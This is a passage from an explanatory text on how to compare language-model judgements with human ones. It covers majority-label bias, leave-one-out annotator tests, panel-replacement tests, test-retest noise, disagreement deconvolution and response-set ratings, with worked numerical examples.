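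None of this measures how much of the disagreement is noise. A 60–40 split has the same effect on the ceiling whether or not the minority meant their answers. Estimating the noise therefore requires information about how stable each person's answers are, which a method called disagreement deconvolution uses.

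## What agreement score should count as good?

GPT-4.1 matched the majority of phone users on 86% of requests, but that number is hard to judge without knowing how often one person would match the majority. Many studies instead report how often two people agree. This comparison favours the model, because researchers score the model against the majority label and each person only against another person.

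### Why two people are the wrong benchmark

Suppose every request in a test splits users 60–40. Two users picked at random agree if both gave the majority's answer or both gave the minority's:

0.6² + 0.4² = 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52

A model that always gives the majority's answer matches the majority label 100% of the time and a random user 60% of the time. A random user matches the majority label 60% of the time and another random user 52% of the time. Comparing the model's 100% with the user's 52% makes the model look almost twice as good as a person, but the two scores have different targets. A fair comparison uses the same target for both, which gives 100% against 60% for the majority label and 60% against 52% for another random user.

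| Split | Two people agree | Model agrees with a person | Model agrees with the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 50.5% | 55% | 100% |
| 60–40 | 52% | 60% | 100% |
| 75–25 | 62.5% | 75% | 100% |
| 90–10 | 82% | 90% | 100% |

Even in the fair comparison, a model that always gives the popular answer agrees with people more often than they agree with each other. This happened with the essential requests in the phone study, where both generic models matched 92% of individual decisions. With majorities of that size, two random participants would have agreed about 85% of the time, or slightly more if the majorities varied. The models could exceed that rate by avoiding the unpopular answer, without understanding anyone better than another user would.

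Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) report the two mismatched figures together in *STATe-of-Thoughts*. They tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5-mini judges arguments for banning single-use plastics as people do. Each of 288 people saw 10 pairs of arguments from a pool of 50 pairs and chose one argument from each. The model matched the majority on 72.0% of the pairs, while two people agreed with each other 56.0% of the time.

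The 16-point gap exaggerates the model's advantage. Since two people agreed only 56.0% of the time, the majorities averaged no more than about 68%. A typical participant would therefore have matched the majority label up to 68% of the time, so the model's lead could be as small as 4 points. With only 50 pairs, the margin of error on the 72.0% is about 12 points, so the study can't show that the model was better than a participant at picking the popular argument.

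Granqvist and colleagues also used two different targets in their drug-discovery study. They compared their model with the majority of five experts, and the experts with each other in pairs.

### How much combining the labels adds

The size of the distortion depends on how often people disagree and on whether the model matches the majority or the minority when they do. We can estimate both from *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, in which three doctoral students and 13 models labelled the same 100 texts for each of 14 yes-or-no tasks.

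The paper reports how often the models agreed with one coder on texts that divided the other two. The average was 66% on the seven tasks with higher human agreement and 65% on the other seven. When two of three coders disagree on a yes-or-no question, the third coder's label decides the majority. The 66% is therefore also the models' agreement with the majority label on divided texts. Siding with the majority on such a text means agreeing with two of the three coders, and siding with the minority means agreeing with one, so the models' agreement with individual coders was lower:

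0.66 × 2/3 + 0.34 × 1/3 = 0.55

Combining the coders' labels can change the result only on texts where they disagreed. The published rates of agreement between coders imply that they disagreed on about 19% of texts in the first group of tasks and 37% in the second. Combining the labels therefore adds roughly 2 percentage points to the models' agreement in the first group and 4 in the second.

That is enough to change the impression the results give. On the second group of tasks, the coders agreed with each other about 75% of the time. By the same calculation, the models agreed with individual coders about 77% of the time and with the majority label about 81%. A lead of 2 points over the humans becomes a lead of 6, although nobody has changed a single label. (These are estimates from averages over seven tasks, so they could be off by a point or so.)

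The paper avoids the problem by comparing the models with individual coders throughout. The 2023 study of GPT-4 as a judge also compared the model with individual people.

### Leaving one person out

Researchers who want to keep a group as the target can set aside one person's answers, score both that person and the model against everyone else, and repeat this for each person.

Setting the answers aside matters because people are more likely to match a majority that includes their own votes. Suppose three random users answer a request that splits the population 60–40. All three agree 28% of the time, and otherwise two of the three match the majority label, so a user matches it with a probability of 0.28 + 0.72 × 2/3, or 76%. The same user would match the majority of three other people only 53% of the time. The model's answer isn't counted in the majority, so 76% would be an unfairly high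 bar for it.

Calderon and colleagues built their Alternative Annotator Test on this idea, for researchers deciding whether a model can label data in place of people. The test requires at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items that they have all answered.

The first step is to leave one person out and calculate an alignment score for both the model and that person on each item. When the answers are categories, the score is the share of the remaining people who gave the same answer. Suppose three people deny a request, two allow it, and the model denies it. If the researcher leaves out someone who allowed it, three of the remaining four people denied it, so the model scores 3/4 and the person left out scores 1/4. If the researcher leaves out someone who denied it, the model and that person both score 2/4.

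The model's advantage probability over a person is the share of items on which the model's alignment score is at least as high as that person's. The researcher also calculates the person's advantage probability over the model. Ties count for both, so the two figures can add up to more than 100%.

A model is much cheaper than a person, so Calderon and colleagues accept one that is slightly worse. They subtract a cost allowance, ε, from the person's advantage probability before comparing it with the model's. They recommend an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. Suppose a model's advantage probability over a crowd worker is 80% and the worker's over the model is 85%. The allowance reduces the worker's to 75%, which is 5 points below the model's. They then use a paired t-test to check whether this margin is larger than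 chance would explain.

Each person has one such test, and the more tests there are, the more likely the model is to win one by luck. The tests are also related, because each person's score depends on everyone else's answers. Calderon and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which requires smaller p-values. With three people, for example, the model beats all three if every p-value is at most 0.027. Otherwise, it beats two if the two smallest are at most 0.018, or one if the smallest is at most 0.009.

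The proportion of people the model beats is its winning rate. It passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

### Ten datasets and no common pass mark

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On eight of the datasets, at least one model passed with a plain prompt. On a ninth, a set of news summary ratings, two models passed after the researchers added four worked examples to the prompt. No model passed the test on the tenth.

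The table shows GPT-4o's results with a plain prompt on the five datasets where the answers were categories.

| Task | Two people agree | GPT-4o matches the majority | Winning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two words | 33% | 38% | 0.50 |
| Emotional support for queer teenagers | 69% | 63% | 0.75 |
| Better of two chatbot conversations | 66% | 68% | 0.00 |
| Framing of climate articles | 79% | 80% | 1.00 |
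| Sentiment in restaurant reviews | 86% | 90% | 0.90 |

No single percentage could serve as a pass mark for all five tasks. GPT-4o passed one task with a majority agreement of 38% and failed another with 68%. The task it passed had 16 possible answers, and people rarely chose the same one, so 38% was a respectable score.

If the test is right, comparing the model with pairs of people gives the wrong result on two tasks. GPT-4o passed the test on emotional support even though it matched the majority less often than two people agreed with each other, and it failed on chatbot conversations, where it did better than the pairs. The test's design explains some of this. Both tasks had expert annotators, so the test made its most generous allowance for the model. The chatbot conversations also had only about two annotators each, so leaving one out usually left a single person to compare with.

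Results can also differ within a dataset, which an overall pass would hide. On photographs of skin lesions, every model that Calderon and colleagues tried passed the questions about colour but did poorly on those about shape, such as whether a lesion was symmetrical.

Majority agreement is more useful for ranking models than for deciding whether one is good enough. To rank models, Calderon and colleagues average each model's advantage probability over all the people. On the five tasks in the table, this ranking was nearly the same as the ranking by majority agreement, with an average rank correlation of 0.92.

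### What a pass depends on

The models that Calderon and colleagues examined failed on nearly every dataset when the cost allowance was below 0.05, and passed on nearly every dataset when it was above 0.3. A researcher who chose the allowance after seeing the results could therefore get almost any verdict.

An advantage probability can also look more impressive than it is, because ties count in the model's favour. Bamberger and colleagues report an advantage probability of 84.1% for GPT-5-mini's judgements of arguments. But two participants gave the same answer 56% of the time, which would count as a tie, and when they differed, each would have been on the more popular side about half the time. A randomly chosen participant in the model's place would therefore have scored about 78%, only about six points below the model.

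The 84.1% also reflects well on the model in one respect. On each pair of arguments, the model does at least as well as every participant if it matches the majority, and otherwise does worse than everyone who gave a different answer. A total of 84.1% therefore means that, on average, about 43% of participants sided with the model on the 14 pairs where it missed the majority. Those votes were close, and a different sample of participants could easily have produced a different majority.

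Ties are a bigger problem when one answer is very common. Experts rated the news summaries for consistency on a scale from 1 to 5, and the majority score was 5 for 89% of the summaries, so a model that always answered 5 would pass. Mistral's small 2024 model gave mostly 5s. Its advantage probability on consistency was 0.87, compared with about 0.45 for the other models, although its ratings of the summaries as a whole barely correlated with the experts'. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rarer majority labels.

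The choice of annotators matters too, because careless ones are easier to beat. Calderon and colleagues therefore want researchers to report how well their annotators agree and to use a smaller allowance if they agree poorly. Unclear instructions can also make people easier to beat. In one task in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, the three coders' chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on the same texts after the researchers wrote clearer rules. A model with an agreement of 0.3 would have looked as good as a person under the original rules but poor under the clearer ones.

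The most serious limitation for measuring user preferences follows from a theorem in the paper. When the answers are categories, a model that always gives the majority's answer has an advantage probability of 1, the maximum. If the person left out gave the majority's answer, the model ties with them. If they gave a different answer, removing them takes a vote from that answer and none from the majority's, so the model wins. Leave-one-out scoring provides a fair human benchmark, but it rewards the same behaviour as majority agreement, so a model could get a perfect score while disagreeing with the same 40% of users on every request.

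### Replacing one answer in a panel

The Alternative Annotator Test also requires the same people to answer all the items, which many studies can't arrange. Participants in the phone study, for example, each decided on at most 52 of the 111 tasks. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is a version for data in which each person answers only some of the items. It puts the model's answer into a panel and measures whether the panel's answers still agree with one another, rather than comparing the model with particular people.

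For each item, the test draws a panel of three human answers at random, then makes a copy in which the model's answer replaces one of them. Omar and colleagues calculate Krippendorff's alpha over all the human panels and again over all the mixed panels. The two values should be similar if the model's answers agree with other people's about as well as a typical person's do.

A small drop is acceptable. With panels of three, the margin is:

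ε = 0.1 × (1 − R)

R is the agreement of the human panels. If R is 0.40, the agreement of the mixed panels is allowed to be up to 0.06 lower, which is 0.34. If R is 0.90, it is allowed to be only 0.01 lower. The margin is therefore stricter where people agree more, and the researcher doesn't have to classify the annotators as experts or crowd workers.

To allow for chance, the test repeats the whole procedure hundreds of times, each time with a new random sample of the items and of the answers to them. The model passes if the drop stays within the margin in at least 95% of the repetitions.

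Omar and colleagues first checked the test on simulated data, where they knew the correct answers and how often the people and the model were wrong. With 200 items, 98% of the models that were more accurate than the people passed, and fewer than 5% of the less accurate ones did. They could make a similar check on one real dataset, which contained small photographs with known labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when there is a correct answer.

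They then applied it to 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Some models can't handle every kind of data, so this gave 201 pairs of a model and a dataset. Models passed in 71 pairs (35%) when prompted to reason before answering, and in 95 (47%) when each model used its best prompt. The second figure is probably a little too high, because trying up to five prompts on the same items gives a model several chances to pass by luck.

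Whether a model passed depended more on the dataset than on the model. Every model passed on star ratings of restaurant reviews, and none passed on four other datasets, including one on hate speech. On a dataset about how lonely a text's writer is, the human panels had an agreement of 0.90, and including Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers reduced it to 0.57. On MultiPref, where experts and crowd workers often judged comparisons of chatbot responses differently, including the same model's answers raised agreement from 0.28 to 0.33.

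A pass means little if people hardly agree with each other. In the simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, because the human answers then matched each other little better than random ones. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2. The participants who judged arguments about plastics had an agreement of 0.118, so a pass on that task would be weak evidence that a model reflects their preferences.

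### Passing overall and failing a group

Omar and colleagues distinguish between collecting human answers to find the one answer that people's judgements have in common and collecting them to learn how people differ. The main test serves the first purpose. It draws answers from everyone, so a large group provides most of them, and a model can pass by agreeing with that group.

In another simulation, the researchers split the annotators into a larger and a smaller group with different correct answers. A model that followed the larger group usually passed. A model that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool, even if it made fewer mistakes by the smaller group's standard than that group's own members did.

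The group-wise variant of AltRA-Test deals with this by running the test separately on each group's answers. Omar and colleagues applied it to DICES, the chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety. They used 13 overlapping groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when the panels included everyone, but only Google's Gemma 3 12B passed in all 13 groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro and both versions of GPT-5.6 failed among the 22 Latinx participants, and one of the GPT-5.6 versions also failed in two other groups.

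These failures were narrow, and a failure only means the data didn't show the model to be good enough. Running 13 tests also gives a good model 13 chances to fail by bad luck. The passes aren't conclusive either, because human agreement was below the recommended 0.2 in eight of the 13 groups. The results are better evidence that an overall pass can't be assumed to hold for each group than that these models misjudge Latinx users.

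Testing by group requires at least three answers per item from every group and knowing which groups matter. For data without group labels, Omar and colleagues propose an equivalence variant, in which a model also fails if it raises agreement too much. A model that always gives the popular answer makes a panel more uniform than the people the panel represents. With a 60–40 split, replacing one of three people with such a model raises the average raw agreement within the panel from 52% to 57%. The main test would count this increase in the model's favor, even though it is a drawback for a researcher who wants to preserve differences between people.

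The equivalence variant needs far more data. In simulations with a slightly wider margin, models exactly as accurate as the people passed only 36% of the time with 200 items and 52% with 300. The variant also checks only how much people disagree, not who disagrees with whom, so a model could pass while giving its unpopular answers on the wrong items.

### When one estimate is worth several people

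A model can also estimate what share of a group would give a particular answer, without choosing one itself. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) found in *From Fallback to Frontline* that one such estimate can be as accurate as the combined answers of three to five members of the group.

The researchers used 120 online comments. For each comment, at least 50 members of a group had said whether they personally found it toxic, and the share who said yes was the target. GPT models estimated this share without seeing any of the answers. For women's judgements, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers. The models were also more accurate than individual people who estimated the share, including people estimating the views of their own group.

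This is less surprising than it sounds, because a few yes-or-no answers are a very rough measure of a group. If 60% of a group would say yes, one member's answer puts the share at either 100% or 0%, and the expected squared error is:

0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

Averaging k members' answers divides this error by k, so for four people it is 0.06. A model's expected squared error is the square of its bias (its average error) plus the variance of its estimates. A model that always gives the same estimate reaches 0.06 if it is off by about 24 percentage points. For example, it could estimate 36% when the true share is 60%. It would then be about as accurate as the average of four people's answers, even though it puts the majority on the wrong side.

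The general condition is that the model's squared bias plus its variance must be smaller than the variation within the group divided by the number of people the model would replace. Models meet this condition most easily when the group's members disagree and researchers can afford only a few answers. They are less likely to meet it for narrow or rare groups, which Amin and colleagues expect models to misjudge more because the training data contains less about them. Having the model reason before answering could also make its estimates worse. The researchers attribute this to the model applying its own definition of toxicity instead of estimating the group's opinion.

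Asking the same model again helps only a little because it gives nearly the same estimate each time, while each additional person makes the human average more accurate. The phone study had at least 90 decisions on each scenario, enough that the measured vote share is typically within about 5 points of the true share in the population it sampled from, so a model's estimate would add little.

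## Should a person's first answer count as what they prefer?

Scoring a model against each user's own decisions avoids favouring either the majority or the minority. The phone study did this, and its personalised models matched about 70% of those decisions. But participants decided on each request only once, and people don't always make the same decision twice. If someone would deny Netflix the microphone on Monday and allow it on Friday, even an accurate model of that person's preferences can fail to match the decision the study recorded.

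### How often people repeat their answers

Test-retest agreement is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, measured it for 1,052 adults in the United States. The participants first spent about two hours telling an AI interviewer about their lives. They then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, filled in a 44-item personality questionnaire and played five economic games for real money. In one game, for instance, they decided how much of a sum to give away. About two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. (The researchers have since revised the study, using a newer model.)

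A subset of 200 participants repeated 80% of their answers to the social survey, 58% of their answers about personality and 53% of their choices in the games.

The personality figure understates how consistent people were, because each item has five possible answers and moving by a single step counts as a different answer. When the researchers averaged the items into scores for five traits, such as extraversion, the scores from the two rounds had a correlation of 0.88. The choices in the games were less stable, with an average correlation of only 0.44. Across all participants, the choices in the two rounds differed by an average of 21% of the possible range, which is not much better than the 28% error from guessing the average choice for everyone.

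Allowing or denying a permission is most like answering a yes-or-no survey question, and participants repeated 88% of those answers. Even on a factual question, whether their mother had worked for pay while they were growing up, only about 92% gave the same answer twice.

### Dividing by self-agreement

To test how well a language model could stand in for each participant, Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the participant's interview and survey answers, except the answers it had to predict. The model's predictions matched 72.8% of the participants' survey answers, while the participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers. Dividing the model's rate by the participants' own rate gives 0.92, which looks like 92% of the best possible result.

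The division is sensible because a model shouldn't lose marks when the person it is predicting is inconsistent. Political moderates, for example, were the hardest political group to predict, with a gap of 5.2 percentage points between them and the easiest group. But moderates also changed their own answers most often, and the gap there was also 5.2 points. Without the second round of questions, the difficulty of predicting moderates would have looked like a weakness in the model.

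The ratio overstates how well the model captures a person's individual preferences, though. A model that used no information about individuals and gave every participant the most common answer to each question would match 59.3% of answers. Dividing that by 79.5% gives about 0.75, so the useful part of the scale starts there rather than at zero.

Correcting for chance makes a large difference. The table compares ordinary ratios with ratios of Cohen's kappa, calculated from the study's rounded figures.

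| Topic | People repeat their answer | Model matches the person | Ratio | Ratio using kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political attitudes and voting | 78% | 71% | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Social and moral attitudes | 79% | 69% | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Self-descriptions | 76% | 68% | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Facts and behaviour | 85% | 81% | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Personality | 57% | 47% | 0.82 | 0.61 |

The ratio is most misleading when people have no view. If everyone answered yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, they would repeat their own answers half the time, and any model would match them half the time. Every model would then get a perfect ratio of 1, even though the answers were random.

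A ratio can exceed 1. In an earlier round of the study, GPT-4o predicted 97% of the answers about mothers' work, which gave it a ratio of 1.05. Its score exceeded the participants' self-agreement because two noisy answers agree less often than one noisy answer agrees with the right prediction, not because the model knew the participants better than they knew themselves.

### The answer a person would usually give

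*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines a person's primary label as the answer they would give most often if they answered the same question many times, paying attention and not remembering their earlier answers. This is a useful definition of the right prediction. The flip rate, f, is the probability that any single answer differs from the primary label.

With two possible answers, a person repeats themselves if neither answer is a flip or if both are. The probability of that is (1 − f)² + f², so the rate of self-disagreement, d, is:

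d = 2f(1 − f)

Solving for the flip rate gives:

f = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

If people contradict themselves 20% of the time, the flip rate is (1 − √0.6)/2, or about 11.3%. This is a little over half the rate of self-disagreement because either of the two answers can be the flipped one.

With a flip rate of f, a model that knew everyone's primary label would match 1 − f, or 88.7%, of their single answers, while people would repeat their own answers only 80% of the time. The highest possible ratio is therefore 88.7 / 80, or 1.11, so a model with a ratio of 1 can still improve.

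The same calculation shows how much of the 30% mismatch in the phone study could be due to users' inconsistency. If phone users were as consistent as people answering yes-or-no survey questions, their flip rate would be about 6%, and a model that knew all their primary labels would match about 94% of their decisions. Such a model would score 70% only if the flip rate were 30%, which means users would contradict themselves 42% of the time. Nobody measured how consistent the phone users were, and decisions about imaginary requests may be less stable than political opinions. But users would have to be far less consistent than the survey respondents for inconsistency to explain the whole mismatch.

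Spearman's correction, a long-established adjustment for correlations, avoids ratios above 1. It divides the correlation between the model and the person by the square root of the person's correlation with themselves. The square root is used because noise in the person's answers enters their correlation with the model once, but their correlation with themselves twice. On yes-or-no questions, Claude Opus 5.5 had a correlation of 0.76 with the participants, whose correlation with themselves was 0.88. The corrected figure is 0.82, after a further small adjustment for the model's own inconsistency. Dividing by 0.88 itself would have given 0.86.

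None of this matters much if the aim is only to rank models. When Park and colleagues scored their simulations against the second round of answers instead of the first, their ranking stayed the same.

### Correcting a vote share

Flips also distort the split between people. Suppose a share p* of users have "deny" as their primary label. The "deny" votes come from the members of this group who didn't flip and the members of the other group who did:

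p = p*(1 − f) + (1 − p*)f

Researchers observe p and want p*, so they rearrange:

p* = (p − f) / (1 − 2f)

With a 60–40 split and a flip rate of 11.3%, p* is 0.487 / 0.775, or about 0.63, so the corrected split is 63–37. With K possible answers, Gordon and colleagues assume that a flip is equally likely to land on any of the others, which gives p* = (p − f/(K − 1)) / (1 − Kf/(K − 1)). They set any negative corrected share to zero.

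Random flips in people's answers pull the split towards 50–50, so correcting for them always moves it further away. Even though people contradict themselves one time in five, the correction only reduces the minority from 40% to 37%.

Anyone who thinks a minority is just noise can test the claim by asking the same people twice. If everyone had the same primary label and the minority consisted entirely of flips, one person asked twice would disagree with themselves as often as two people asked once disagree with each other. In a 60–40 split, two random people disagree 48% of the time. If one person asked twice gives different answers only 20% of the time, most of the disagreement between people must reflect real differences.

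The full method, disagreement deconvolution, corrects the split for every item in a test. It then draws at least ten new labels per item from the corrected shares and scores the model against them. The agreement ceiling for primary labels is the accuracy a model would get on these new labels by always following the majority.

Researchers rarely have enough repeated answers to calculate a flip rate for every item, so Gordon and colleagues group items that divided people to a similar degree and use one rate for each group. If there are no repeated answers, they predict each annotator's labels from those of similar annotators, as a film recommendation system would, and count the wrong predictions as flips. This estimate can be far too high, because someone with an unusual but firm opinion is also hard to predict. On a set of web pages rated for adult content, repeated answers gave an average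 flip rate of 5.4%, but the prediction method gave 22.6%.

### From 0.95 to 0.73

Gordon and colleagues tried the method on 1.8 million online comments that Google's Jigsaw unit had collected for detecting toxic language. Four to ten people had rated each comment, and the data included over 100,000 repeated ratings. The best published model had a ROC AUC of 0.95 on the usual test against majority labels.

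ROC AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a model ranks items. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A classifier that matches every majority label has a ROC AUC of 1 on the usual test, but it scored 0.734 against individuals' primary labels. Gordon and colleagues also trained a real model, and its ROC AUC fell from 0.973 on the usual test to 0.726 against primary labels.

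The classifier's recall was only 0.494, so about half of all the "toxic" labels were on comments that the majority considered harmless. It must have been right about 97% of the "not toxic" labels, because when a classifier gives only two scores, its ROC AUC is the average of the shares it gets right in each class.

A model that gave graded scores could beat the ROC AUC of 0.734 that Gordon and colleagues describe as the best any classifier could achieve. Predicting the majority label gives the highest possible accuracy, but not necessarily the highest ROC AUC. Suppose 40% of people find one comment toxic and nobody finds another toxic. A classifier that follows the majority gives both comments the same score, whereas one that outputs vote shares ranks the disputed comment higher and so gets a better ROC AUC. The 0.734 still shows how badly majority labels represent individual raters.

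Most of the fall in the classifier's ROC AUC from 1 to 0.734 came from real disagreement. The ROC AUC was 0.697 without any correction for flips, so removing the estimated noise raised it by only 0.037. Questions with clear answers needed little correction. The test cases seem to include the 177 passages about presidents that Snow and colleagues used in 2008, and on those a classifier that followed the majority matched 99.7% of primary labels.

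The researchers checked the method on 2,662 cases in which someone had rated the same comment at least three times, which made their most frequent answer a fair estimate of their primary label. Correcting single ratings moved the classifier's accuracy 27% of the way towards the accuracy calculated from these estimates, and its ROC AUC 36% of the way.

### When one side wavers more than the other

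The formulas assume that people on both sides flip equally often, which is doubtful for permissions. A user who usually allows requests might deny one because it appeared at a bad moment, while someone who is careful about privacy may rarely allow one by accident.

Which side has the majority can depend on who we assume contradicts themselves. Suppose again that 60% of answers are "deny" and people contradict themselves 20% of the time. The table shows how the primary labels split under three such assumptions.

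| Who flips | Usually deny | Usually allow |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides, equally often | 63% | 37% |
| Only people who usually deny | 72% | 28% |
| Only people who usually allow | 47% | 53% |

In the last row, the people who usually allow the request are the true majority, but they answer "deny" 25% of the time, so a single round of questions puts "deny" ahead by 20 points.

Asking everyone twice wouldn't show which row is right, because in all three cases, out of 100 people, 50 would deny the request both times, 30 would allow it both times and 20 would give one answer of each kind. A third round would begin to separate the rows, since the number who denied the request all three times would be about 44, 42 or 48, depending on the row. These differences are small, so the study would need many hundreds of people.

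Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that sharpening the split may not reduce noise if people's consistency varies. They think this failure is unlikely with many annotators, because an unusual number of people would have to flip on the same item by chance. This argument works for chance flips, but not when something about the request makes one side waver more, because adding annotators then reproduces the same distortion.

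### More than one acceptable answer

Someone who gives different answers on different days may not have made a mistake on either day. Gordon and colleagues give the example of a fact checker whose verdict on an article depends on which part they focus on. The fact checker might accept either verdict, yet a model gets credit only for the one they would give more often. The researchers suggest future methods could weight each error by how much the person would mind it.

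Later work has approached the problem by changing the question raters are asked. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study what happens when a rater who considers several answers reasonable has to pick one. Instead of forced choice, they propose a response set, in which the rater marks every answer that could reasonably apply.

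A 60–40 vote can result from very different sets of acceptable answers. If 60 of 100 phone users choose "deny" and 40 choose "allow", each user might find only their own choice acceptable. Or the 60 might slightly prefer "deny" but not mind allowing the request, while the other 40 would be annoyed by a denial. In that case, "allow" is acceptable to all 100 users and "deny" to only 60. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone can't reveal how many people would accept both answers, unless the format includes an option that means both are acceptable.

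They suggest adding a "maybe" option, with instructions to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. The phone study's "not sure" option differed because it didn't distinguish people who couldn't decide from people who didn't mind.

Forced choice can also favour the wrong model. Suppose raters and two models label 100 comments as toxic or harmless, and 30 of the comments could reasonably be given either label. The raters label all 30 toxic to be safe. The first model also identifies these 30 as borderline but labels them harmless, and it agrees with the raters on the other 70, so its forced-choice agreement is 70%. The second model labels the 30 borderline comments toxic and gets 20 of the clear ones wrong, yet it scores higher, at 80%.

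Guerdan and colleagues found this kind of reversal in experiments with 11 rating tasks and eight commercial models. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh by forced-choice agreement. When the researchers used response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's judgements were 30% less consistent with people's. This was the largest loss in the study, so it is a worst case rather than a typical one. The models are now old, but newer ones don't remove the problem, because it comes from the format of the question.

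Comparing a model's probabilities with people's vote shares doesn't remove this problem either, because the vote shares also come from forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues recommend estimating, for each answer, the probability that a rater would include it in their response set, meaning the answers they consider reasonable. Unlike vote shares, these probabilities can add up to more than 1. Whoever uses the model can then decide how to handle borderline cases. A content moderator, for example, might remove anything that is toxic on at least one reasonable reading.

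### How much do people accept?

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let people accept as many answers as they liked. They wrote prompts based on online discussions in Malaysia and had three language models answer each one. For each of 107 prompts, three of the twenty Malaysian participants marked every response as acceptable or not.

The researchers give the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Both answers are defensible, and a majority label would discard one of them.

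On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to at least two of the three participants. Only 21 prompts had exactly one such response. Keeping one winner per prompt would therefore usually discard a response that most of the participants had accepted.

But the 79% follows almost entirely from how readily people accepted responses. They accepted 625 of 963, or 65%. If each person independently had a 65% chance of accepting each response, at least two of three people would accept a given response 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have two or more such responses. The result shows that participants often found several responses acceptable, but not that the accepted responses reflected different cultural or regional points of view. Chua and colleagues rely on participants' written reasons to support that claim.

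They also report that keeping only the winner makes one response look dominant. The response labelled A won 57 prompts, B won 36 and C won 14, even though participants accepted B slightly more often than A (220 times to 212). A's lead probably comes from the way ties were broken. With three participants per prompt, ties for first place are common, and if every tie went to the letter that comes first in the alphabet, acceptances at these rates would produce about 58, 35 and 14 wins by chance. This is a good argument against keeping a single winner, though a less fundamental one than the paper makes.

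Accepting an answer is also a weaker judgement than preferring it, since someone might accept all three responses to a prompt and still have a clear favourite. A model scored only on acceptability could give everyone tolerable answers but never the ones they preferred, so acceptance is better used alongside a person's choice than in place of it.

### What asking again can separate

Suppose a user denies a weather app's request for their location, then allows the same request two weeks later. They may have tapped the wrong button one of those times. They may have changed their mind, perhaps after finding the local forecast useful on holiday. Or they may not care either way. The two answers alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

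More answers from the same user help distinguish a slip from a change of mind. If the user denies the request three times, allows it once and then denies it twice more, the odd answer was probably a slip. If they deny it three times and then allow it three times, they have probably changed their mind, and a model should follow the newer answers. The primary label is the most frequent answer, so this second case would produce a tie. If the user had denied the request four times before allowing it three times, the primary label would still be "deny", which would be out of date.

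Few studies can ask anyone the same question six times, but timing can separate slips from changes of mind on average. Slips are about as common after two weeks as after two years, whereas real changes accumulate. If researchers ask the same people on three occasions, they can estimate the reliability of the answers, meaning the share of the variation that isn't noise:

reliability = (r₁₂ × r₂₃) / r₁₃

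Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second occasions, and so on. Suppose r₁₂ and r₂₃ are both 0.60. If r₁₃ is also 0.60, opinions haven't drifted, and the reliability is 0.60. If r₁₃ is only 0.50, some people have really changed their opinions, and the reliability is 0.72.

Park and colleagues compared their results with reliability estimates by Hout and Hastings, who used General Social Survey panels interviewed every two years. The estimates averaged 0.73 on 131 shared questions. Noise alone should limit the correlation over two weeks to about that level, and real changes of opinion would lower it further. But participants' first and second answers correlated at 0.81. Park and colleagues conclude that few opinions changed in two weeks, and that some people may have remembered their first answers. Answering online instead of to an interviewer may also have made participants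 more consistent. If memory played a part, the 80% understates the noise in people's answers.

Indifference is harder to detect. An indifferent user who picks at random will give a mixture of answers, but so will someone who cares a lot and finds the decision difficult. An indifferent user who always taps the button on the left will look consistent. The direct way to identify indifference is to ask the user whether the other decision would also have been acceptable. If the user says yes, neither decision should count as an error by the model.

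A person can give the same answer every time without having a considered preference. Someone who believes that "allow" shares their location only once may allow every request, which gives a test-retest agreement of 100%. To find out whether they would still allow it if they understood the permission, a researcher has to explain what it does and ask again. The explanation should be neutral, unlike the one-sided reasons that the phone users read before endorsing the model's decisions.

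## What can be measured with vote shares, groups or individuals instead?

Careful questions improve people's answers, but researchers still have to decide what to compare a model with. The alternatives to a majority label for each request are to keep the full split of votes, choose whose votes count, or score the model separately for each person.

| Standard | What it needs | What it detects | What it can miss |
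|---|---|---|---|
| Vote shares | Many answers to each item | Whether the model knows how divided people are | Who is on each side, and which decision to make |
| Chosen groups | Answers from each group, and a decision about how much each group counts | Whether counting different people changes the result | Differences within a group |
| Individuals | Many answers from each person | Whether the model suits that person | How the wider population is divided |

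### How far is a model from the split?

A simple measure is the total variation distance:

D = ½ × Σ |qₖ − pₖ|

Here qₖ is the probability that the model gives to answer k, and pₖ is that answer's vote share. The distance is 0 if the two distributions match exactly and 1 if they don't overlap. The table shows this distance for the weather app, where 60% of users would deny the request.

| Model's probability of "deny" | Distance from the 60–40 split | Matches the majority label? |
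|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.39 | Yes |
| 60% | 0 | Yes |
| 45% | 0.15 | No |

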